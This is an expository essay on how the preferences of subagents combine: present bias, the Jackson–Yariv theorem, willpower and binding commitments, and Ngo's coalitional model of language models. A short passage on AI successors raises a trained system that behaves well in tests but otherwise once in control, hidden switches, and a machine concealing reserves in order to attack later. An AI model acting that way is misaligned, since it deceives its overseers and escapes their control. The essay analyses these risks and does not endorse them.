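Suppose that a person's two subagents agree about the facts and get the same utility from whatever she receives, but discount the future differently. The patient subagent multiplies utility by 0.9 for each period of delay, and the impatient one multiplies it by 0.5. Whenever they can choose between a utility of 10 now and 13 one period later, the patient subagent prefers to wait, because 13 × 0.9 = 11.7. The impatient one prefers to take the 10 now, because 13 × 0.5 = 6.5.

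If they have equal weights, the merged agent's discount factor for each delay is the average of theirs:

| Delay | Patient | Impatient | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 10 periods | 0.3487 | 0.0010 | 0.1748 |
| 11 periods | 0.3138 | 0.0005 | 0.1571 |

The merged agent takes 10 now, because 13 a period later is worth only 9.1 to it. But it prefers 13 in period eleven (worth about 2.04) to 10 in period ten (worth about 1.75). The impatient subagent hardly cares about anything so far away, so the patient one's preference decides the choice. Economists call this pattern, in which an agent is less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones, present bias.

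Replacing the weighted sum with another way of merging the subagents doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed this in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a working paper whose theorem was published under the same title in 2015. They call a merged agent time-consistent if its ranking of two plans stays the same when both start a period later, and doesn't depend on what happens in periods where the plans coincide. They proved that if the subagents' discount factors all differ, any reasonably smooth way of combining them produces a merged agent that can't both be time-consistent and respect unanimous preferences, unless one subagent is a dictator.

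To see why, suppose the merged agent uses a single discount factor of 0.7. Someone offers it a change that adds 47 to its utility now, takes away 140 in the next period, and adds 100 in the one after that:

- Patient subagent: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2
- Impatient subagent: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2
- Merged agent: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Both subagents want the change, one mainly for the early gain and the other mainly for the late one, but the merged agent refuses it. We can construct an offer like this for any single factor between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent with a factor outside that range is more patient or more impatient than both subagents, and is even easier to exploit. An agent that maximizes the equally weighted sum accepts the change because it multiplies utility two periods away by 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25, instead of 0.49.

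Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three people, whose discount factors are 0, 1/2 and 1. In one version of it, they can keep what they have, or choose between two plans that change their utilities over three periods:

| Plan | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −60 | +60 |
| B | +20 | −60 | +30 |

The first and third people prefer A to keeping what they have, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer keeping what they have to B. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the students May asked about marriage partners.

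In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) looked for present bias when people decide for others. Sixty participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three other people in the room. Another participant's choices determined each participant's pay, which averaged $39 plus a $5 fee.

The experimenters needed groups whose members had different but known discount factors, so they calculated the payoffs from factors that they had assigned. In one pair of choices, the first member had a factor of 0.2 and the second a factor of 0.9, while the third got 80 cents in every case. The alternatives were 105 cents at once or 160 a period later, and then the same amounts with an extra period's delay:

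| Alternative | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at once | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 after one period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Anyone who maximises the total takes the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second. More than a third of the participants did this. Across all pairs of this kind, 75% were present-biased and only one participant was time-consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

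The main sessions showed participants only the final payoffs, with no dates or delays. Participants didn't have to wait and couldn't go back on a plan. People made similar choices in control sessions that showed coloured tokens with exchange rates representing the discount factors. So the experiment is good evidence that people who try to balance others' interests produce present bias without intending to, but it doesn't show whether real groups abandon their plans when the time comes to carry them out.

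### Carrying the weights forward

Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't show this either. Their definition of time consistency compares preferences an agent has at a single time. The merged agent prefers 10 now to 13 next period, and also prefers 13 in period eleven to 10 in period ten. Its choice in period ten depends on which weights it uses then.

From the starting point, the plan counts utility in period ten at 0.9¹⁰ for the patient subagent and 0.5¹⁰ for the impatient one. If the agent carries these numbers forward as weights, it keeps to the plan. If it goes back to equal weights, it doesn't:

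| | Patient's weight | Impatient's weight | 10 at once | 13 a period later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Period 10, weights carried forward | 0.997 | 0.003 | 10 | 11.7 | 13 |
| Period 10, weights reset | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |

This is the same arithmetic as in the rain case, with discount factors in place of probabilities. The two cases become identical if the subagents discount the future only because they doubt they will survive. Suppose the patient subagent thinks there is a 10% chance in each period that everything ends, and the impatient one thinks the chance is 50%. If they are still there after ten periods, Critch and Russell's rule multiplies the patient one's weight by 0.9¹⁰ and the impatient one's by 0.5¹⁰, because those are the probabilities they gave to surviving that long.

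Subagents who want different things can also benefit from letting influence shift over time. Suppose Alice and Bob's machine works for ten hours in every period, they agree about the weather, and Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 and Bob one of 0.5. They might start with a ratio of five to one in Bob's favour:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's hours | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
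| Alice's hours | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

Bob considers this plan as good as getting 6.8 hours in every period, and Alice considers it as good as getting 6.2. No fixed division could give them both that much, because their shares would have to add up to ten hours.

By period ten, Bob has had most of the hours he cared about and gets about eight minutes, so he would like to return to the original ratio. But if Alice expects them to do this in every period, she expects 1.7 hours each time and won't agree to the plan. The bet on the rain has the same weakness. If the owners go back to equal weights once it starts raining, Alice was right but gets five hours, the same as she would have had without the bet.

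In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that carries its weights forward and measured when the losing owner would want to leave. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn rewards, and they call it negotiable because the owners negotiate the starting weights. The agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach the first goal and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed 20% of its moves would slip.

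In the first test, the ice wasn't slippery. The agent set out for the second goal, but turned towards the first goal after eight successful moves in a row. The owner who expected slips had given those successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the other owner's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second test, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The owner who believed that moves always succeed had given this failure a probability of zero, and so permanently lost all influence.

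Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how much reward the losing owner would expect, according to that owner's own beliefs. In the first test, the loser's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. In the second, they collapsed after a single move. Desai and colleagues note that the losing owner may be tempted to end the cooperation. The agent can keep shifting the weights as agreed only if neither owner can take it back.

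## A drinker's resolution: whether agreements between parts of one agent can bind

A person can resolve each morning to stop drinking and take the resolution back each night. *Breakdown of Will*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, describes the writer John Cheever as someone who often makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon.

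Suppose the drinker's morning and evening subagents could agree on something, such as wine on Saturdays and none during the week. What would hold the evening subagent to it on a Tuesday? People who call such an agreement binding could mean any of four things:

- Outside enforcement: another person, or a locked cabinet, makes drinking impossible or expensive.
- Self-enforcement: drinking tonight would cost her something she already cares about tonight, because it would spoil many later evenings too.
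- Alteration: she changes herself, or builds a successor, so that no part of the resulting agent wants to break the agreement.
- Resolute choice: she could drink and would rather drink, but she carries out the plan anyway.

### Locking the cabinet

The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who act as if two selves took turns being in command. With an ordinary change of mood, a traveller who knows she will want to watch a film tonight normally asks for a hotel room with a television, but a traveller with a self-command problem and the same expectation pays extra to have the television disconnected. Schelling thinks the first traveller has a kind of internal referee who is fair to her wants at different times, and the second has none. The second traveller's selves can hardly negotiate, since they are never present together.

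So the self in command turns to other people for help. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling suggests letting someone else hold your car keys, or having a friend leave you at a cheap motel without a telephone and pick you up after eight hours' work.

The law gives limited help to people who want to bind themselves. In the United States, a guest at a health farm can't authorise the management to hold her when she later asks to leave. She can get round this by giving someone else an interest in the contract. For example, a person who wants discipline can join the Army, which will enforce her enlistment for its own reasons. Schelling imagines a state that enforces private vows, perhaps with a permanent warrant to search the drinker's home for alcohol. He doesn't endorse this, and points out that people might bind themselves to contracts they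 regret.

None of these methods requires the subagents to agree. If the morning subagent locks the cabinet, the evening subagent loses its drink and gets nothing in return. Schelling illustrates the difficulty with Captain Ahab, who begs the sailors not to cauterise the stump of his leg, although it will save his life. Schelling first thought the sailors should obviously ignore him, but then found that he couldn't weigh an hour of extreme pain against a life, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's life. He concludes that when he supports the sailors he is simply taking sides.

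Outside enforcement can therefore uphold a fair bargain, but it can uphold one subagent's victory over another just as well. Schelling suggests in a footnote that each self might appoint an attorney to negotiate and enforce a deal that benefits both selves, but no court would recognise such a deal.

### A promise with one party

The drinker might instead promise herself to stop. But the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and here she is both. As Schelling says, someone who can promise herself never to smoke can also release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Thomas Hobbes used this argument in 1651 to show that a sovereign is not bound by his own laws.

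One reply is that a promise can bind someone until they are released from it. If Alice promises to drive Bob to the airport, she is bound even though Bob could release her at any moment. Likewise, the drinker breaks her promise if she pours a glass without first deciding to release herself. The promise therefore does constrain her, but only slightly, since she can make that decision on her way to the kitchen.

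Another reply is that the promise was made to her morning self, who isn't there at night to release her from it. Schelling notices that we think this way about friends. If a friend asks us to keep him from driving drunk and later demands his keys, we feel we owe something to the sober man we will face tomorrow. But if the morning self is a separate person from the evening self, then the evening self never made the promise.

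More plausibly, she remains one person throughout, and a release counts only if she gives it with a clear head. This rules out any release she gives after the third glass, but not one she gives because she changes her mind while sober, before the first.

The release argument doesn't apply if the subagents are distinct and exist at the same time. The would-be clarinettist's music subagent could promise her security subagent to practise law until the mortgage is paid, and only the security subagent could then release the music subagent from that promise. The promise would make sense, though they would still need something to enforce it. So the argument counts against agreements between parts only if the supposed parts are really one party.

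### Making tonight a test case

Ainslie's account of willpower starts from how people discount delayed rewards, and it doesn't need a promise or an enforcer. Suppose a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. For a drinker, a drink tonight has an amount of 6, and staying sober has an amount of 10 but its benefit arrives a day later. When the drink is in front of her, its value is 6 and the value of sobriety is 10/2 = 5, so she drinks.

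Twelve hours before the time she would drink, she values the drink and staying sober equally, at 4 each. Any earlier, she prefers to stay sober. If she usually drinks at ten at night, then at seven in the morning she values sobriety at 3.81 and the drink at 3.69, so she resolves not to drink. After ten in the morning, she no longer wants to keep that resolution.

Now suppose the temptation comes every five days, and she treats tonight's choice as a choice for a whole series of evenings:

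| Evenings counted | Total value of drinking | Total value of staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 7.55 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 8.21 | 8.30 |

Once she counts five evenings together, she prefers to stay sober, even with the drink in front of her. The later evenings are far enough away that one extra day of waiting hardly matters, so sobriety is worth more to her on each of them. If her values instead halved with every day of delay, she would prefer drinking by the same proportion on every evening, and counting more evenings would not change her mind.

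Ainslie (2021) calls this resolve in *Willpower with and without effort* and contrasts it with suppression, or keeping one's attention away from the temptation. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular measure in a legislature by attaching it to a more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by refusing to let opponents speak while its supporters hold the floor. Suppression takes constant effort, while successful resolve can come to feel like an effortless habit.

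As a contract between subagents, resolve has an advantage over the locked cabinet because the evening subagent herself prefers to comply. But staying sober tonight lowers her utility by 1 unit, and being sober on the next four evenings would raise it by only 1.10. She therefore prefers to comply only if she expects staying sober tonight to raise her chance of being sober on each of those evenings by at least 91 percentage points. If she counts ten evenings, 61 points are enough.

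After several lapses she may think that tonight makes no difference, which makes drinking her best choice. She can also declare tonight an exception. If she believes that drinking on a birthday sets no precedent, it puts nothing else at risk. The same incentives can therefore support years of sobriety or years of drinking. Ainslie accepts this in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, saying that self-prediction can produce "self-enforcing intertemporal contracts" but that prior incentives don't determine a unique set of preferences.

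### Experiments on bundled choices

Psychologists have tested the arithmetic by having people make one choice that covers several occasions. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person was roughly indifferent between the two. In other rounds they divided the same totals into three or nine instalments. Participants were willing to wait longer when a choice covered several instalments, and longest when it covered nine.

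Keeping the totals constant improved on earlier experiments with people, in which bundling also increased the amount of money at stake. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger totals might have explained their results. Stein and Madden also compared the choices with the predictions of a sum like the one in the table. They found no significant difference on average, but a stricter test didn't establish that the choices and predictions were equivalent.

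*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports an experiment with cigarette smokers in which bundling had a stronger effect on delayed losses than on delayed gains. This is encouraging for the drinker, because much of what she is trying to avoid is a series of delayed losses.

In these experiments, though, the researchers did the bundling. A participant who chose nine instalments couldn't reconsider after the first, whereas the drinker chooses again every five days. Two other experiments, one by Kirby and Guastello and one by Hofmeyr and colleagues, come closer to her situation. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, both divided participants into three groups. The first group chose separately on each occasion. The second did too, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would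 usually predict the later ones. The third had to make a single choice for the whole series. The suggestion alone made people more patient, and the single choice made them more patient still.

The second group matters most because nothing bound its members except what they believed about themselves. The evidence is still thin. The review includes only four bundling experiments, one of which found no effect, and making a few choices about money is very different from years of drinking. Monterosso and Ainslie argue in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction* that bundling matters for addiction in particular, but they apply the theory without testing it.

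It is also unclear how many people discount this way. Ainslie acknowledges that when researchers analyse adults' financial choices one person at a time, exponential curves fit about half of them better. Bundling does nothing for people who discount exponentially. He answers that these adults presumably started out as impulsive children and learned to compensate. That may be true, but it makes his theory harder to test on adults, since he can count both patterns in its favour.

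### Whether tonight's choice causes tomorrow's

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that Ainslie's drinker confuses evidence with causes. Staying sober tonight may be a good sign that she will stay sober next time, but it doesn't make her do so. She will be just as free then as she is now. If her later choices don't depend on tonight's, she might as well drink tonight and stay sober afterwards.

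In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009), a philosopher who works on willpower, compares this with Newcomb's problem. A billionaire who predicts people's choices with 99.9% accuracy lets you take either the first of two boxes or both. The second contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million if he predicted last night that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the first box is excellent evidence that you are about to be rich, but it can't change what he put in it.

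People sometimes act to give themselves good news. Holton cites an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) in which people kept their hands in cold water longer if they thought this indicated a strong heart. Trying to produce the sign made it less reliable. Holton suggests that resisting temptation may be different, because there is no hidden condition for the behaviour to misrepresent. If someone refrains from smoking in order to see herself as a person who can refrain, she is still refraining.

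Another, more ordinary reply to Bratman is that the drinker's choice tonight affects her later choices through her memory and expectations, whereas the billionaire fills his boxes before you choose. If she stays sober, she will have more reason to think her resolutions last, so she will have more to lose by drinking next time. But if she already knows for certain how strong her will is, she learns nothing from tonight's choice, and Bratman's objection applies in full.

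*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes another worry about this kind of reasoning. If I excuse a choice by predicting that I will behave badly later, I treat my later conduct as a feature of my situation, like the weather, even though it is up to me. The drinker does this whenever she reasons that she may as well drink tonight because she will drink on Friday anyway. A defender of Ainslie can accept that this reasoning is evasive and still hold that many resolutions collapse this way.

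### Keeping to a plan without enforcement

Garrabrant's couple need resolute choice to move to Atlanta without a fight. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, arguing mainly that resolute agents do better by their own standards than agents who must spend resources to constrain themselves.

In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) gives an example of what an agent loses when her selves can't bind one another. At the start of tea, she would like one biscuit best, then none, then two. After the first biscuit, she will want a second. If she foresees this and has no way to stop herself, she eats none, even though she prefers one biscuit to none at every stage, so her selves pass up a Pareto improvement. To avoid this, she could bet a colleague that she will stop at one, or give the rest of the packet away. Simply intending to stop would be easier, but in standard decision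 theory, making a plan doesn't by itself motivate anyone to follow it.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, tries to explain how it could. His example is a person with a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner who, halfway through the meal, ranks two glasses above one "just this once". Obeying the policy merely because she adopted it would be what he calls policy worship, so he offers two arguments:

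- Her policy organises her conduct over months or years, while her ranking of the second glass concerns only this evening. The policy therefore has a better claim to represent where she stands.
- She knows that she will regret the second glass and will be glad if she refuses it. Someone who plans her life normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge undermines her present ranking.

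Holton gives a counterexample to the test of regret. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lifelong commitment to whichever he is with. He would be rational to stick to one of the vows. But if he is a contented man, he won't regret breaking it, and if he is a discontented one, he won't be glad he kept it.

The test has a worse problem when subagents have made a bargain, as Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. You don't have to drink it to get the money. By tomorrow you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill, so you won't regret not drinking. Bratman's second argument therefore gives you no reason to drink, and it gives Bob no reason to honour his gamble on cake prices after he has lost. A drinker is usually grateful the next morning that she kept her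 resolution, but the losing side of a bet has nothing further to gain from keeping its word.

Gold proposes treating a person as a team whose members are her selves at different times. A member can ask "What should I do now?" or "What should I, over my whole life, do, and what is my part in it?" If she asks the second, she will conclude that she should stop at one biscuit. But Gold says either answer can be instrumentally rational, depending on which agent the present self identifies with, so we need some other reason to prefer the second question. Bob can likewise ask what would be best for him or what would be best for the coalition. Gold's theory explains how he could keep the deal, but it doesn't require him to.

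In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo asks why a later, wiser version of an agent would honour a burdensome commitment made by an ignorant earlier one. He suggests an appeal to symmetry: if I break my past self's commitments, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? He hopes that many agents would settle on keeping such commitments, partly because intelligent agents can often satisfy their past selves with little sacrifice, but he calls the idea speculative. Bratman's objection to Ainslie also applies here. Breaking my past self's commitment doesn't by itself cause my future self to break mine, unless that self learns from my example.

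### Changing the agent or building a new one

Some of Schelling's methods change the person rather than her surroundings. For example, the drinker can take a drug that makes alcohol nauseating, so that her evening subagent no longer wants to drink. Her subagents then don't need a binding agreement, because none of them would gain by breaking it.

Machines might go further and replace themselves. In the merger that Wei Dai proposed, two AIs build a third and hand their resources to it. The successor keeps the agreement because the agreement is its utility function. Nick Bostrom argues that agents with almost any goal have reason to preserve that goal, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. If that holds for the successor, it will preserve the agreement without supervision.

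All the risk therefore comes before and during the handover. Each machine has to check several things:

- The design does what they agreed. If the successor is a program that someone wrote, they may be able to prove this. If training produced it, good behaviour in tests may not show how it will behave once it controls everything.
- The machine they build actually runs that design. Both of them must be able to watch the construction, since an honest blueprint is no protection against a hidden switch.
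- Neither of them keeps a reserve or a copy of itself. A staple machine that hid a tenth of its factories could attack the successor later, or force it to renegotiate.
- Neither has to go first. They could transfer their resources in small instalments, so that a cheat gains only one instalment, or put everything under locks that need both keys.

The parties must also consider what the agreed words will mean later. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to go to heaven, and who then learns that neither exists. A successor that discovers its goals rest on a similar mistake must reinterpret them, and its makers will no longer be there to explain what they meant.

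The pizza contract, in which John and David each give up a veto, needs something to make them keep it. Two friends can use outside enforcement, or repetition may be enough if they order every week. If the two offers are equally likely, the contract is worth 0.5 a week to each friend, and either would gain 1 by using a veto he had promised to waive. If a breach would end the contract for good, each keeps his word as long as he values next week's utility at least two thirds as much as this week's. For repetition to work between subagents, they would have to remember breaches and care about later pizzas.

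Wentworth and Lorell suggest that in a single agent, a designer, evolution or training might merge the preferences. Such a process alters the agent, removing the vetoes before any subagent can use them, so no one has to enforce the contract. But the agreement then no longer explains the result. David and John chose terms that left both of them better off, whereas a training process selects for its own measure of success. It could produce an agent with complete preferences that give David's tastes no weight.

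### Whether the parts are only a description

A sceptic can say that the drinker never had separate parts for an agreement to bind. In 2015 the economists Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied models in which a person's choices come from combining several selves' utility functions by a rule that may depend on the available options. They counted a person's inconsistencies, meaning the ways her choices change when options she wouldn't choose are removed, and showed that models with more selves can account for more of them. For one class of rules, about five selves per inconsistency are generally enough. Without a limit on the number of selves, such a model can fit almost any behaviour, so it predicts almost nothing.

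The flexibility comes from the rule as well as from the selves. If the rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, even a thousand selves add up to one ordinary utility function, which can't explain any inconsistency. Under range normalisation, where the weights depend on the options, two moral theories were enough to make the choice of a hospital depend on whether leaving the money in the bank was also an option.

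The sceptic can also point to discounting. If a group of subagents each discount exponentially, and those with discount rate r get a weight of e^(−r), the average of their discount factors after t days is exactly 1/(1 + t). So the drinker could have a single hyperbolic curve of the kind Ainslie describes, or she could be a coalition of patient and impatient subagents that returns to the same weights every evening. Either way, she would make the same choices between dated rewards, and bundling them would have the same effect.

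The usual answer is to limit what the selves can be like before looking at the data. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did this in 2006 with a model of one patient long-run self and a succession of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can restrain a short-run self, but doing so reduces utility, and the reduction grows with what the short-run self gives up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink is worth 6, sobriety is worth 10, and the effort of restraint subtracts half the value of what the short-run self forgoes. Resisting is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 6, so she resists. She would also give up as much as 3 to have no drink in the house, because she could then have the 10 without the effort. If she is tired or distracted and the effort subtracts 80% instead, resisting is worth only 5.2 and she drinks.

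Both predictions could turn out to be false. The second agrees with an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, in which people who had to remember a longer number chose cake over fruit salad more often. The model also predicts that higher costs of self-control make people put off unpleasant tasks for longer. An ordinary utility function over outcomes can't explain why anyone would pay to remove an option, as Schelling's traveller did.

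A restricted model can predict well even if its two selves are only a convenient description. Fudenberg and Levine show that their game has the same solution as a decision problem for one agent who dislikes exercising self-control.

Better evidence would come from changing one part of the supposed mechanism and leaving the rest alone. The four kinds of binding make different predictions about when the drinker's resolution will fail:

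| Change | Locked cabinet | Repetition | Nausea drug | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight is the last temptation she will ever face | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A friend gives her the key | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| She learns that sobriety has no benefits for her | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Differences in mental effort would help to distinguish resolve from suppression. If Ainslie is right, remembering a long number should weaken self-control much more in someone who is suppressing an urge than in someone whose resolve has become a habit. He also says that suppression has at least one apparent correlate in brain activity, and that future imaging studies might detect resolve by the opposite pattern.

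To show that subagents make agreements, researchers would need to identify the parts independently of the choices they are supposed to explain, and then change what one of them could get without a deal. Suppose the drinker's evening subagent has been trading sober weekdays for wine on Saturdays, and a lock then makes weekday drinking impossible. A bargaining model predicts that she will drink less on Saturdays too, because the evening subagent can no longer offer sober weekdays in return. If she has a single utility function in which the days don't affect each other, her Saturday drinking should stay the same.

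## A language model as a coalition: agents described by their parts

Suppose the drinker's subagents have agreed on wine on Saturdays, and then someone invites her to a wedding on a Wednesday. Subagents that bargain over outcomes would have to settle every such case in advance. Richard Ngo, who used his cake case to argue against the weighted sum, proposes that they bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead. For example, they could vote, or each take charge of one type of decision. A weighted sum also gives an answer in cases nobody foresaw, but a subagent can't tell beforehand how much it will get of what it wants. If it has a vote or is in charge of some decisions, it at least keeps some control.

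Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, which is hard to achieve even in simple cases. One of his examples is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice cuts two pieces she considers equal, she gets half the value of the cake. But if she knows Bob's tastes, she can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets about three quarters of the value. Under this rule, each of them can secure at least half by their own standards, which may be enough for subagents that distrust each other, but honesty isn't Alice's best choice.

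### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's fuller proposal uses separate mechanisms for beliefs, plans and values.

The coalition's beliefs come from a prediction market. A subagent that thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 can pay 0.6 for a share that pays 1 if it rains, and expects to gain 0.3. It would expect to lose money if it paid more than 0.9. By contrast, the usual way to combine forecasts is to average them, giving more weight and credit to confident ones, which lets a subagent gain influence by sounding surer than it is. A market also lets subagents specialise in what they know best, and one that notices a contradiction between two prices can profit by correcting it.

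Plans are chosen by auction. A subagent can profit from predicting a single step of a plan, but to carry out a plan it needs control over all the steps. Ngo would let subagents bid for that control, with the winner collecting whatever reward the plan earns. If the agent simply adopted the plan with the highest claimed value, a subagent whose plan was worth 5 could win by claiming 20. In the auction, a winning bid of 20 would cost it 15 more than it got back. (It might still bid less than 5 if it thought it could win cheaply.)

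The agent's values come from votes because no later observation could settle a bet on what it should value. Ngo therefore adopts the random ballot from the moral parliament. The votes produce a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent judges a plan by how far its results diverge from that distribution.

Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this. He has no proof, and his main support is Critch's work on machines whose owners gain or lose influence according to how accurate their forecasts are. He also hasn't shown that the three mechanisms still encourage honesty when combined. Suppose the would-be clarinettist's security subagent wants her to practise law. It could buy shares in "orchestras will close" even at a price it considers too high, because buying raises the price and makes the orchestra look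 like a worse plan. It would expect to lose money on the shares, but might care more about her career.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo also warns that when many subagents weigh in on every decision, the boundaries between them can break down, as they do in organisations that grow dysfunctional with age. He suggests giving subagents clearly separate responsibilities or reorganising them from time to time, but notes that they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

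### Whether the procedure is only a detour

The main objection to this account is the frontier argument. If every merger on the Pareto frontier produces an expected-utility maximiser, with at most a coin toss needed first, it is unclear why capable subagents would settle for a parliament.

Ngo thinks realistic agents can't reach the frontier, but he accepts that coalitions and expected-utility maximisers would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning. He compares this limit to Stockfish, a chess program that makes moves that defy ordinary chess intuition after calculating enough variations to confirm that they work. An agent that could plan that precisely in the real world wouldn't need its subagents' hunches. Other agents should let a subagent object that a clever plan will probably fail, even if the subagent can't explain why in the plan's own terms. Combining everything into one framework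 tends to lose such objections, just as merging political factions loses some of what each faction cared about.

A critic replied that such a coalition is unstable because its subagents could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that a random leader is very far from the frontier. How far depends on the options, but tossing a coin for control does leave both of the would-be clarinettist's subagents worse off than they would be under the part-time arrangement. They could avoid this by randomly choosing the weights for a sum of their utilities instead, and the critic's objection would still apply.

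Another commenter thought coalitions were unnecessary, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with each other. This is a good defence of describing agents as coalitions, but it doesn't show that a coalition would choose any particular procedure. Ngo's reply to the frontier argument also relies on procedures being more robust than a utility function when planning is imperfect, and he admits he has no formal account of robustness.

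### Parts and wholes of the same kind

Another difficulty with procedures such as a parliament is that they turn their members' preferences into a decision, but it isn't obvious that they have preferences themselves. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher who works on what he calls hierarchical agency, wants a theory to describe parts and wholes with the same kind of object. The same theory could then describe a person both as a whole made of subagents and as a part of a company. Weighted sums meet this requirement, because a weighted sum of utility functions is another utility function. Ngo hopes to meet it by treating the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals.

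Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet it with a mathematical model in which every agent is a probability distribution. They have language models in mind. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. The definitions work for any finite set of outcomes:

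- An agent i is a distribution Pᵢ that gives every outcome some probability. Acting alone, it brings about outcomes with those probabilities.
- Its welfare from an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so it likes an outcome more the more probable it makes it.
- The agents merge by logarithmic pooling. Each has a weight βᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the merged agent's distribution is P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
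- An agent benefits from the merger if its expected welfare is higher under P than under Pᵢ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the merged agent's log probability of an outcome is a weighted sum of the members' log probabilities, minus a constant. This is Harsanyi's formula with a final step that converts utilities back into probabilities. If we replace a member with several subagents that pool to the same distribution and divide its weight among them, the merged agent stays the same. So we can apply the model at any number of levels.

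Describing a language model as a coalition has some basis in how most of these models work. Their last layer converts a total score for each token into a probability, so if those totals are sums of contributions from different components, the model is a logarithmic pool of those components.

### When everyone gains

With equal weights, pooling two agents means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling. The table uses natural logarithms for the changes in welfare:

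| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Merged agent | Change for agent 1 | Change for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.62, 0.38 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.71, 0.29 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.08 | 0.041, 0.918, 0.041 | +0.016 | +0.016 |

In the top row, the square roots are √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.566 and √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.346, which rescale to 0.62 and 0.38. Agent 1 prefers the outcome it considers more likely, so it gains only if the merged agent gives that outcome a probability above 0.8. Agent 2 prefers the other outcome, so it gains only if the merged agent gives agent 1's favourite a probability below 0.4. The pooled probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities, so both lose. If they have the same favourite, as in the middle row, the less confident agent gains and the more confident one loses. Lee and colleagues prove from these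 cases that with two outcomes and two different agents, no weights can make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

With three outcomes, both agents can gain. In the bottom row, agent 1 nearly rules out the third outcome and agent 2 nearly rules out the first. Multiplying their probabilities makes both outcomes unlikely, which leaves more probability for the middle one. For any number of agents, and any weights that don't all go to one agent, there are distributions over three or more outcomes from which every agent gains. The construction resembles the bottom row, with a shared outcome that every agent considers almost certain and a private outcome for each agent that the others nearly rule out.

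In other groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Even if a merger benefits an agent, it may harm one of that agent's subagents. For example, a person might gain overall from joining a hard-working team even though the part of her that wants to sleep loses.

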